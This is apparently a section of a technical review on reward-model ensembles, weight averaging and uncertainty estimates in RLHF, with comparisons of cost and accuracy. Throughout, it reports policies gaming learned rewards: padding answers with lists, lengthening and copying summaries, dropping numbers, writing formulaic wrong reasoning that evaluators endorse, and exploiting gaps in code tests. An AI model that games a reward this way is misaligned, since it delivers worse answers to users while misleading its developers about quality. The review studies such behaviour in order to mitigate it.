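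Using models from different families did not prevent overoptimization in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The reward was based on how likely language models were to answer "Yes" to a question about each solution. Averaging the judgments of a Qwen, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model made the reward smoother than with one evaluator, but performance still collapsed late in training. The Qwen evaluator was the policy itself, so it changed during training. The experiment used only the average, so it is unknown whether taking the lowest of the four judgments would have prevented the collapse.

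## Errors that all members share

An ensemble can catch an overrated answer only if some of its members score it lower. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, rather than a gold model's, to look for kinds of answers that every member overrates. They found five, even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

### Two kinds of ensemble from one pool

The team pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models per task at each size. They combined these into two kinds of five-member ensemble. A fine-tune ensemble uses five reward models that started from the same pretrained model, while a pretrain ensemble uses one from each pretraining run. No pretraining run covered the whole text collection, so each used a different sample of it.

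The team used three tasks. Zhai and colleagues also used two of them, Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and assistant dialogues (Helpfulness). The team split the 44,000 Helpfulness examples evenly between the reward models and the policy. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward is a prediction of whether the article supports the summary. The team trained the reward models for this task on labels for single texts, so it needed no preference pairs.

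Two automatic judges evaluated the results. One was a reward model built on T5-XXL, which was larger and more accurate than the ensemble members. It was trained on the same data, however, so it could share their errors. The other was PaLM-2-Large, a general language model from Google that was not trained on the preference data. It compared each pair of answers eight times in each order, and the majority vote determined the winner. Because this was expensive, the team used it only for the largest reward models.

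### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. Each of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other models then scored its choice. The table gives the average scores.

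| Who scores the summary | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain measured by models with different pretraining was only about three quarters of the gain measured by the selecting model. Scores from models with the same pretraining revealed about half of this overestimate, and less than 30% of it at the two smaller sizes. Even the gain of 1.68 may be too high, since it can include errors that all 25 models make.

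Two of the largest reward models picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases when they had the same pretraining, and in 26% when their pretraining differed. Random picks would match in under 2% of cases. During PPO, the models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged, most when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining differed.

Underspecification means that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data behave differently elsewhere. The preference data leaves many reward models equally plausible, and randomness in training determines which one a developer gets.

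### Best-of-n with each kind of ensemble

The next table shows how often the T5-XXL judge scored the selected answer above an answer from the starting policy. It covers the largest reward models, with 64 candidates per prompt on TL;DR and 32 on Helpfulness.

| Rule | TL;DR, fine-tune | TL;DR, pretrain | Helpfulness, fine-tune | Helpfulness, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
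| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble did better than single reward models, whose win rates averaged 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness. On TL;DR, pretrain ensembles that used the mean reward lost about a third fewer comparisons than a single model, and fine-tune ensembles that used the mean lost about a seventh fewer.

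The choice of rule made little difference, and the mean did best in all four columns. Conservative rules did slightly better only on TL;DR with smaller reward models. At the smallest size, for example, subtracting the standard deviation raised a pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

PaLM-2 also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single models on both tasks. Its ratings were significantly higher for pretrain ensembles than for the alternatives on TL;DR, but did not differ significantly between the kinds of ensemble on Helpfulness.

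### PPO under two judges

For PPO, the team trained a separate policy at each KL weight, long enough to roughly converge. A smaller weight lets the policy move further from its starting point, and if that lowers the judge's score, the policy has overoptimized. The table gives T5-XXL's scores on TL;DR for ensembles that used the mean.

| Reward model size | KL weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
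|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, every method overoptimized. At the middle size, only the pretrain ensemble kept improving as the KL penalty weakened. At the largest size, no method's score declined, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well. With a KL weight of 0.5, scores at this size differed by less than 0.04, because a policy that stays close to its starting point has little chance to exploit the reward model's errors.

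Policies trained with the same KL weight can have different KL divergences, so Eisenstein and colleagues plotted the judge's score against divergence. With the median rule, pretrain ensembles consistently gave the best trade-off on TL;DR and Helpfulness. On XSum/NLI, both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly. The team suspects that all the reward models there learned the same easy strategy of rewarding short summaries.

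With PaLM-2 as the judge, win rates fell at high KL divergence in cases where T5-XXL had shown less sign of overoptimization, though pretrain ensembles still matched or beat the others at a lower divergence. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models can therefore miss part of the overoptimization. The team raises a similar concern about an earlier Anthropic experiment, which optimized against one reward model and measured the results with another. The two reward models were trained on separate comparisons, but their base models were pretrained on the same data.

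### Five failures that survived

The team then examined the policies' answers by hand and found five patterns that PPO had greatly amplified. They measured each pattern in policies trained with single 770-million-parameter reward models and in a policy trained with the mean of a pretrain ensemble.

On Helpfulness, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After PPO, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five single reward models and with the ensemble. Averaging therefore left the bias toward lists about as strong as it was in the most biased members.

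On TL;DR, training with PPO against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and made them copy more from the post. The longest sequence of text that a summary shared with its post also doubled. Human labelers slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but PPO increased both far beyond anything in the data.

On XSum/NLI the drift went the other way, toward shorter summaries without numbers. One article gives the ages of four brothers charged with fraud and the years of the alleged offense. A summary that omits all of these can't get any of them wrong, so a reward for factual consistency favors it, even though it is less informative.

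These examples show that shared failures exist, but not how common they are, because the team chose them after seeing the answers. Nobody asked people whether the new answers were worse, and some users may well prefer a list. The evidence is strongest for the missing numbers and the doubled summaries, since both work against the purpose of a summary.

### Why the members did not disagree

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, members agree because PPO can push answers far from the boundary between good and bad ones, into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Members tend to disagree near that boundary, where small differences in training change how they classify an answer.

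A simple example shows why conservative scoring may not help. Suppose three members add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each item in a list. A ten-item list gains 10 points on average, while the standard deviation between members grows to only 0.8. The lowest score rises by 0.9 per item and the mean minus one standard deviation by 0.92, so both rules reward longer lists almost as much as the mean does. A variance penalty grows with the square of the length, so longer lists eventually score lower, but with λ = 0.5 the highest-scoring list would have 150 items.

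Afrin and Shihab prove that the ensemble's scores alone can't reveal a shared bias toward lists, because the scores would be identical if lists really deserved the extra points. Detecting the bias requires outside evidence, such as new human judgments.

It is less clear why all the members gave higher scores to answers with lists. Preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often, so the labels didn't favor lists directly, but lists may be correlated with another feature that the labels did favor. The members also shared the same architecture, text collection and preference data, none of which change with the random seed.

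### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles with conservative scoring could practically eliminate overoptimization. The members of their ensembles differed only in fine-tuning, and Eisenstein and colleagues found this to be the weaker of two kinds of ensemble. The two papers' findings differ largely because they used different data and different judges.

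In the 2023 experiments, the same gold model labeled the comparisons and judged the results, so any preference the proxies learned from it counted as correct. The added label noise was random, but human labels can contain consistent preferences that every ensemble member learns and PPO then exaggerates. Evaluation with PaLM-2, which had no part in the training data, was also more likely to reveal these shared errors.

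The two teams also trained differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score and KL divergence during a run. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its current divergence, so it may exploit the reward model less than it could.

The results conflict less than the conclusions. Coste and colleagues also needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization in PPO, and conservative scoring helped in one of the Google experiments. With 770-million-parameter fine-tune ensembles on TL;DR, reducing the KL weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score when the reward was the ensemble mean, but raised it slightly, from 1.53 to 1.58, when the reward was the mean minus the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation didn't prevent a collapse with the smallest reward models.

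### What follows for shared backbones

Eisenstein and colleagues did not test linear-layer or LoRA ensembles, so any conclusion about these variants is an inference. But they classify Zhai and colleagues' LoRA ensemble as a fine-tune ensemble because all its members start from the same pretrained model.

Linear heads on one backbone share even more than the members of a fine-tune ensemble do, and LoRA members still share the frozen weights beneath their adapters. Both designs should therefore keep most of the errors that come from pretraining. They could still be useful, because in Best-of-n on TL;DR, the fine-tune ensemble's mean achieved about 40% of the pretrain ensemble's improvement over a single model.

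*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) supports this inference. The researchers trained LoRA reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, then had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with the Gemma model, the Llama model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love", lower.

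When training on 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third and then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. One-word answers are a narrow test, but if training with adapters leaves such a bias in place, five adapters on one Gemma backbone would probably all inherit it.

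Some evidence suggests that ensemble members do disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports what it calls substantial variances, from 3 to 14, between the scores of ten heads on a single Gemma backbone. Banerjee and colleagues' measurements suggest that much of that spread may come from differences in the heads' zero points. In the skin-lesion experiments of *LoRA-Ensemble*, LoRA members also disagreed more than fully fine-tuned models. Even when members disagree about many answers, they can all overrate answers formatted as lists.

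### Do different model families make different mistakes?

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* warns that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model can make the same errors, which limits how much an ensemble can recover. Recent measurements suggest that combining models from different developers gives less independence than one might hope, though it is an obvious next step if separate pretraining runs of T5 are still too similar.

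Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families as judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, the errors of nine judges had an average pairwise correlation (φ) of 0.44, which made their average about as reliable as that of two independent judges. The nine judges' majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. With the same individual accuracies but independent errors, the majority vote would have been right about 99.5% of the time.

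Choosing models from different families reduced correlation only slightly. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation was 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them. The three most similar pairs, including Claude and Gemini, each combined models from different families. On RewardBench the difference was larger, at 0.11, but the panel had only two same-family pairs. These were all general language models prompted to judge, so reward models trained on preferences could behave differently.

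Choosing the best model from each family can increase the average correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli did this, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93 independent votes on the sentence test, whereas seven judges with the original average correlation would have been worth 2.09. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more generally that individually accurate models made more similar errors, as did models that shared a developer or base architecture.

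Panels in Afrin and Shihab's tests had a similar problem, with four judges from a pool covering three families equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. In a mathematics test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and at least one answer was right for 37% of the problems. The average of five judges selected a right answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate data. The average did significantly better than a typical single judge, but it still selected a wrong answer for most of the problems that had a right one available.

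Mixing model families can reduce some biases but not others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa, an older Transformer. The DeBERTa model favored wordy answers, while several newer ones penalized them, so averaging their scores could cancel some of this error. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure", so no average of their scores would remove this preference. Adding this kind of hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

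Shared preference data can cause shared errors even when the base models differ. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied two Gemma and two Llama reward models, all trained on the Skywork data. They rewrote answers to make them vaguer or fuller of jargon and asked people which version was better. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time for both changes. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The models may have learned a stronger preference for jargon from this slight imbalance. The published results are averages over the four models, so they don't show whether each bias was equally strong in all of them.

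Developers who assemble an ensemble from popular reward models may also get less variety than they expect. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that more than half of the top 30 models on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on Llama 3. Still, *BaseReward* reports that ensembles built on two model families improved accuracy on both image and text benchmarks. None of these studies ran the most direct test of mixing families, which would be to train one policy on a mixed-family ensemble and another on a single-family ensemble of the same size.

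Some researchers use models from different families to check a reward rather than supply it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of a GPT, a Gemini and a Claude model to score a policy's answers against lists of criteria. The panel's verdict on each criterion requires all three to agree. The study treats the panel as a stronger reference than the training reward, but not as ground truth, since all three models can be wrong together.

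*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows how that can happen during training. Its policy learned to write formulaic reasoning that most of its four evaluators endorsed, even though the solutions were wrong. In runs with a single evaluator, the researchers prevented this collapse by including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through extended training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly when they did it for 1%.

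## Costs, single-model alternatives and present use

An ensemble needs memory to store its members and computation to run them. Sharing a backbone always saves memory, but it saves computation only if the members also share the backbone's output features, which linear heads do and LoRA members don't.

### Parameters and memory

For a backbone with M weights, a linear head with L and an adapter with A, Zhang and colleagues give the size of a k-member ensemble as k(M + L) for separate models, M + kL for linear heads, and M + kL + kA for LoRA.

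In a three-member ensemble built on a Llama backbone with a nominal 7 billion weights, each linear head has 4,096 weights. LoRA adapters are larger. If each adapter has rank 8 and changes the query and value matrices, two of the square matrices that each layer uses to pass information between tokens, it adds 65,536 weights per matrix. Across the backbone's 32 layers, that makes 64 matrices and about 4.2 million new weights per adapter. A weight takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit formats, so a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB, the figure in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

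| Design | Weights | 16-bit memory | Backbone passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 1 |
| Three separate models | 21 billion | 42 GB | 3 |
| Three linear heads | 7 billion + 12,288 | 14 GB | 1 |
| Three LoRA members | 7 billion + 12.6 million | 14.03 GB | 3 |

The adapters and heads of all three LoRA members take about 25 MB. Even at rank 64 they would take only 200 MB.

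Developers can also shrink a full ensemble by storing its weights less precisely. With 4-bit weights, Gemma 3's 27-billion-parameter model takes 14.1 GB, so three such copies would need less memory than one 16-bit copy. Google DeepMind briefly retrained the Gemma 3 models for 4-bit storage, and reward models might need the same retraining to keep their scores accurate.

Training needs far more memory than scoring. A common setup uses 16 bytes per trained weight to store the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages for the optimizer. Fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 112 GB, plus memory for intermediate results. Training the k members of a full ensemble one after another keeps peak memory at that level but takes k times as long as training one. Training an adapter on a frozen backbone takes little more than the backbone's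 own 14 GB. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the whole backbone, so their LoRA ensemble still reaches the higher peak.

### Why LoRA members need separate passes

A Transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it reads, so a 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations per token. A linear head adds about 8,000 operations for the entire answer, so running three heads takes practically the same compute as running one.

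An adapter in the first layer changes the input to every later layer, so each member's computation differs from that point on. Three LoRA members therefore need about as much arithmetic as three separate models. Placing adapters only in the last 8 of 32 layers would let the members share the first 24, reducing the total from 3 passes to 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5. However, sharing those layers could make the members' errors more alike.

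Fu and Xue timed separate reward models using TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. One reward model took 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 answers, and an ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds, or 4.04 times as long. Training the ensemble took about four hours, compared with one hour for a single model. A LoRA ensemble would avoid storing four backbones but would save little scoring time.

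### What PPO and Best-of-n pay

PPO usually uses four models: the policy, the starting policy for the KL penalty, the value network and the reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters, full training takes 112 GB of memory each for the policy and value network and 14 GB each for the other two, or 252 GB in total. Two more reward models add 28 GB, or 11%.

A run that already fills its GPUs has no room for even this seemingly modest increase, which is why Zhang and colleagues could not run PPO with a full ensemble. The increase is proportionally larger if developers save memory elsewhere. If they train the policy and value network with small adapters on separate frozen backbones, the four models take little more than 56 GB, and two more reward models raise that by half.

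PPO also needs every member's score before it can compute the next update. Developers can move members in and out of GPU memory, but they have to do so every round. Running the reward models on separate GPUs solves the memory problem but requires more hardware.

The extra computation may matter less. The policy generates an answer one token at a time, while a reward model can process a finished answer's tokens in parallel, so scoring often takes a small part of each round. At the speeds Fu and Xue measured, scoring 256 answers takes about 3 seconds with one model and 12 with four. Tripling the scoring time makes a round 10% longer if scoring originally took 5% of the round, and 40% longer if it took 20%.

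Best-of-n needs less memory when responses aren't needed immediately, because developers can save the candidates and score them all with one ensemble member before loading the next. But they must repeat the computation for every new prompt, whereas a policy trained with PPO no longer needs the reward models.

The natural alternative to an ensemble in Best-of-n is to sample more candidates. If the policy and the reward model are the same size, generating an answer and scoring it once take roughly equal amounts of arithmetic. Each candidate then requires two units of arithmetic with one reward model and four with three LoRA members or three separate models. A developer could therefore use the same amount of arithmetic to generate and score either 100 candidates with three members or 200 with one reward model.

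If errors are normally distributed and as large as the variation in true quality, sampling more answers and using an ensemble give equally good results when the correlation between members' errors is about 0.5. More sampling is better at higher correlations, and the ensemble is better at lower ones. Generating text usually uses a GPU less efficiently than scoring does, which somewhat favours the ensemble. For linear heads this trade-off hardly exists, because extra heads add almost no computation.

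### Averaging weights instead of scores

Averaging the weights of several linear heads gives a single linear head whose score is exactly the average of theirs. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) extend this idea to the entire reward model. They fine-tune several models, average each weight across them, and score answers with the resulting single model.

For a Transformer this is only an approximation. Let δ_i be the difference between member i's weights and the average weights, r̂ the averaged model's score for an answer, and g the gradient of that score with respect to the weights. If the differences are small, member i's score is

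r_i ≈ r̂ + g · δ_i

The differences δ_i sum to zero, so the mean of the members' scores is approximately r̂. The approximation gets worse as these differences grow. Ramé and colleagues therefore start all members from the same pretrained model and first train the linear head on frozen features, so that fine-tuning distorts those features less. They make the members differ by varying the data order, learning rate and dropout, and by starting from different checkpoints of one supervised fine-tuning run.

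The method depends on shared pretraining, so it can't merge the separately pretrained members that Eisenstein and colleagues found most robust. It also can't merge models with different architectures.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging weights can be better than averaging scores. In their simplified two-layer model, each training run learns a particular feature with probability p. With many members, the feature's weight is proportional to p under score averaging and to p² under weight averaging, because the feature has to survive averaging in both layers. If 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 20% learn an accidental pattern in the mislabeled data, the useful feature gets 4.5 times the weight of the accidental one with score averaging (0.9 to 0.2) and about 20 times with weight averaging (0.81 to 0.04).

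An experiment with 25% of the training labels reversed supports this prediction. The weight-averaged model fitted the reversed labels less closely than the ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies, although the gain was less than about one percentage point for the plotted pair of models. By the same argument, if every run learns to favor long answers, p is 1 and neither method reduces the bias. Ramé and colleagues name length as an example of a bias that their method would probably copy.

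Their main experiments used Reddit summaries, with preference labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model. They trained policies with a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. A policy trained on the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single reward model. PaLM-L also judged these comparisons, so the experiment could not reveal errors the reward models had learned from PaLM-L's labels.

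Weight averaging delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Averaging ten models instead of six postponed the decline without raising the peak, perhaps because the four added models were less accurate. The comparison with score averaging is less complete because Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, to save computation. Averaging the weights of two models worked better than that ensemble, a fairer comparison than six models against two.

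The averaged model produces one score and no measure of disagreement. Coste and colleagues' experiments suggest that this loss matters less in Best-of-n than in PPO. Averaging provided most of the ensemble's advantage in Best-of-n, while the disagreement penalty provided more than half of it in PPO. Developers could keep the original members to measure disagreement, but they would then have to run a full ensemble again.

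### Merging several experts

Fu and Xue's method, UMM-RM, builds the variation into one training run by using a mixture of experts, in which parallel versions of a layer's feed-forward part process each token. The feed-forward part handles tokens one by one, after the attention matrices have passed information between them.

1. Copy the feed-forward part of each converted layer into eight experts. One is shared by all tokens, and a router chooses among the other seven.
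2. Train the model on preferences. The shared expert has a weight of 75% for every token, and the two, four or six experts that the router picks divide the remaining 25%.
3. Average the eight experts' weights into one ordinary layer. The shared expert keeps its 75%, and the method learns the other seven proportions from 1,000 preference pairs.

The merged model is the same size as an ordinary reward model and takes the same time to score a batch, 382 milliseconds, compared with 914 before merging. Training takes about two hours, which is twice as long as training a single model and half as long as training four.

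The merged model's quality depends on the weight given to the shared expert. When that weight was only 10%, the learned reward rose late in training while the gold score fell. A weight of 75% gave the highest peak gold score, but 50% gave the highest final one. Merging may also remove some useful variation. With six active experts, the merged model's gold score peaked higher and then declined, while the unmerged model's score generally kept rising.

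In the same PPO experiments, merged models trained with four or six active experts generally reached higher gold scores than a weight average of three reward models. They did not consistently beat the ensemble mean, so the evidence is stronger for faster scoring than for better answers. Like weight averaging, merging produces only one score, so the disagreement signal is lost.

### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

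Developers can get uncertainty estimates from a single model by estimating how firmly the training data determines its weights. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* does this for the last layer, using one backbone pass and a calculation with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factors that give extra weight to comparisons for which the model's prediction is ambiguous, so that the matrix is easy to update as new labels arrive.

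Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply the same idea to LoRA weights. They train one reward model with an adapter and then use a Laplace approximation. This treats the trained weights as the peak of a bell-shaped distribution over plausible weights, which is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide where it is nearly flat. With Σ for the covariance of that distribution and g for the gradient of an answer's score with respect to the LoRA weights, the variance of the score is

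Λ(x,y) = gᵀ Σ g

Suppose there are only two weights. The data constrains the first well, leaving a variance of 0.01, but barely constrains the second, whose variance is 1. If one answer's score changes by 2 for each unit of the first weight and doesn't depend on the second, the score has a variance of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. If another answer's score depends in the same way on the second weight alone, its variance is 4. A penalty on variance would favor the first answer even if both had the same mean score.

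This method needs only one set of weights, but computing g takes a backward pass for each answer. With a frozen backbone, a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so each answer needs the equivalent of about two forward passes, compared with three for a three-member LoRA ensemble. The covariance matrix for 4.2 million LoRA weights would have about 18 trillion entries, so practical versions have to approximate it.

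Yang and colleagues tested the method in nearly the same Best-of-n setup as Coste and colleagues, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a 70-million-parameter reward model. With the single model, the gold score fell at large n, and subtracting a multiple of the variance or the standard deviation gave considerably better results. Ensembles also did much better than the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved them further. The paper shows these results as curves. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method also helps in RLHF, but their results section covers only Best-of-n.

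The combined method probably understates uncertainty. Yang and colleagues assume that the ensemble members' errors are independent, so averaging five members with a variance of 1 each gives a variance of 0.2. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, the variance would be 0.76. Their formula also leaves out how much the members' scores differ, which ordinary ensembles use to estimate uncertainty.

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty only around one trained solution, so it can't show what a different pretraining run would have led to. A bias that the training data strongly supports also leaves little uncertainty in the weights. The approximation can therefore miss many of the same errors as the ensemble disagreement it replaces.

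*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) takes another Bayesian approach. Its reward model infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations in its input, so users can also steer it towards new preferences without retraining.

### Intervals with a coverage guarantee

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one reward model to predict a range of possible ratings. The model learns from ratings of individual answers instead of comparisons between answers, so its scores have a fixed zero point.

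The model outputs several quantiles, such as the value that the rating should stay below 90% of the time. For that quantile, the training loss is 0.9 for each point by which the prediction is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high, so the prediction that minimizes the average loss is the value that ratings exceed 10% of the time. The median serves as the reward.

The predicted quantiles can be wrong, so the researchers adjust the range with a technique called conformal prediction.

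1. Set aside 20% of the training data for calibration.
2. For each calibration answer, find the smallest number m such that the narrowest run of m neighboring gaps between quantiles contains the actual rating.
3. Choose a value of m large enough for about 90% of the calibration answers.
4. For a new answer, use the narrowest run of that many gaps as the interval. A wide interval means high uncertainty.

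The resulting intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average if the new answers come from the same distribution as the calibration answers. Policy training breaks this condition because it changes the kinds of answers the model produces. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable, so the guarantee is weakest where overoptimization is most likely.

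The table gives R² for the reward model's predictions of ratings on the half of test answers with the lowest estimated uncertainty. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. The baseline in the first column has no uncertainty estimate, so its R² is for a random half.

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate | Deep ensemble | Conformal method |
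|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

A method can score well here by predicting ratings accurately or by selecting easy answers, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking and better alignment, but their experiments cover only the reward model. They leave broader tests of RLHF training to future work.

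The method is designed for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an alternative to PPO that needs no value network. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. In one example, a concise, useful answer scores 8 and a wordy answer full of buzzwords scores 20. The mean of the group of four is 9, so the useful answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets +1.66.

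To reduce the influence of uncertain rewards, Pan and colleagues estimate a noise variance v_i from each interval's width. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to estimate the real variation, s², and define the new advantage, with μ for the group's mean, as

[s² / (s² + v_i)] · (r_i − μ) / s

If the wordy answer has a noise variance of 84 and the other three have 4 each, the wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.47, but the useful answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to about −0.19. Training still slightly discourages the useful answer because the method uses the ordinary mean, which the exaggerated reward raises. Giving uncertain answers less weight in the mean could fix this.

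### GRPO, automatic checks and present use

Pan and colleagues describe GRPO and similar algorithms as the mainstream way to train policies, and they consider ensembles too resource-intensive for this training. But GRPO frees memory for an ensemble by removing the value network, which lowers the requirement in the 7-billion-parameter example from 252 to 140 GB. Using three separate reward models instead of one would raise it to 168 GB, still well below PPO with one, but would triple the computation for scoring.

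GRPO's groups also make it easy to give ensemble members a common zero point. Developers can subtract each member's average score over the group before combining the scores, as they can with the candidates in Best-of-n.

However, dividing by the group's standard deviation means that tiny errors in the reward can have a large effect when a group's answers are about equally good. If four answers score 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05, the last one gets an advantage of about 1.6, almost as large as that of the answer that scored 20 in the other example. Averaging several ensemble members makes such errors smaller, but the division scales up whatever remains.

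For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward with an automatic check that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Such checks leave no role for an ensemble of reward models, although a policy may still learn to exploit gaps in the tests. Qualities such as helpfulness are harder to check this way, so learned reward models remain useful for them.

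Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The rewards came from running code, from known answers to mathematics problems, and from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. The reward models followed Ramé and colleagues' method, so developers trained several but needed to run only the averaged model during policy training.

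This is direct evidence that a laboratory has used a method derived from reward ensembles in a released model family. It does not show how much the averaging helped, because the ablation experiments in the technical report focus on architecture and vision. One model family from March 2025 also cannot show how common ensembles or weight averaging are at other laboratories, or whether Google DeepMind still uses them.
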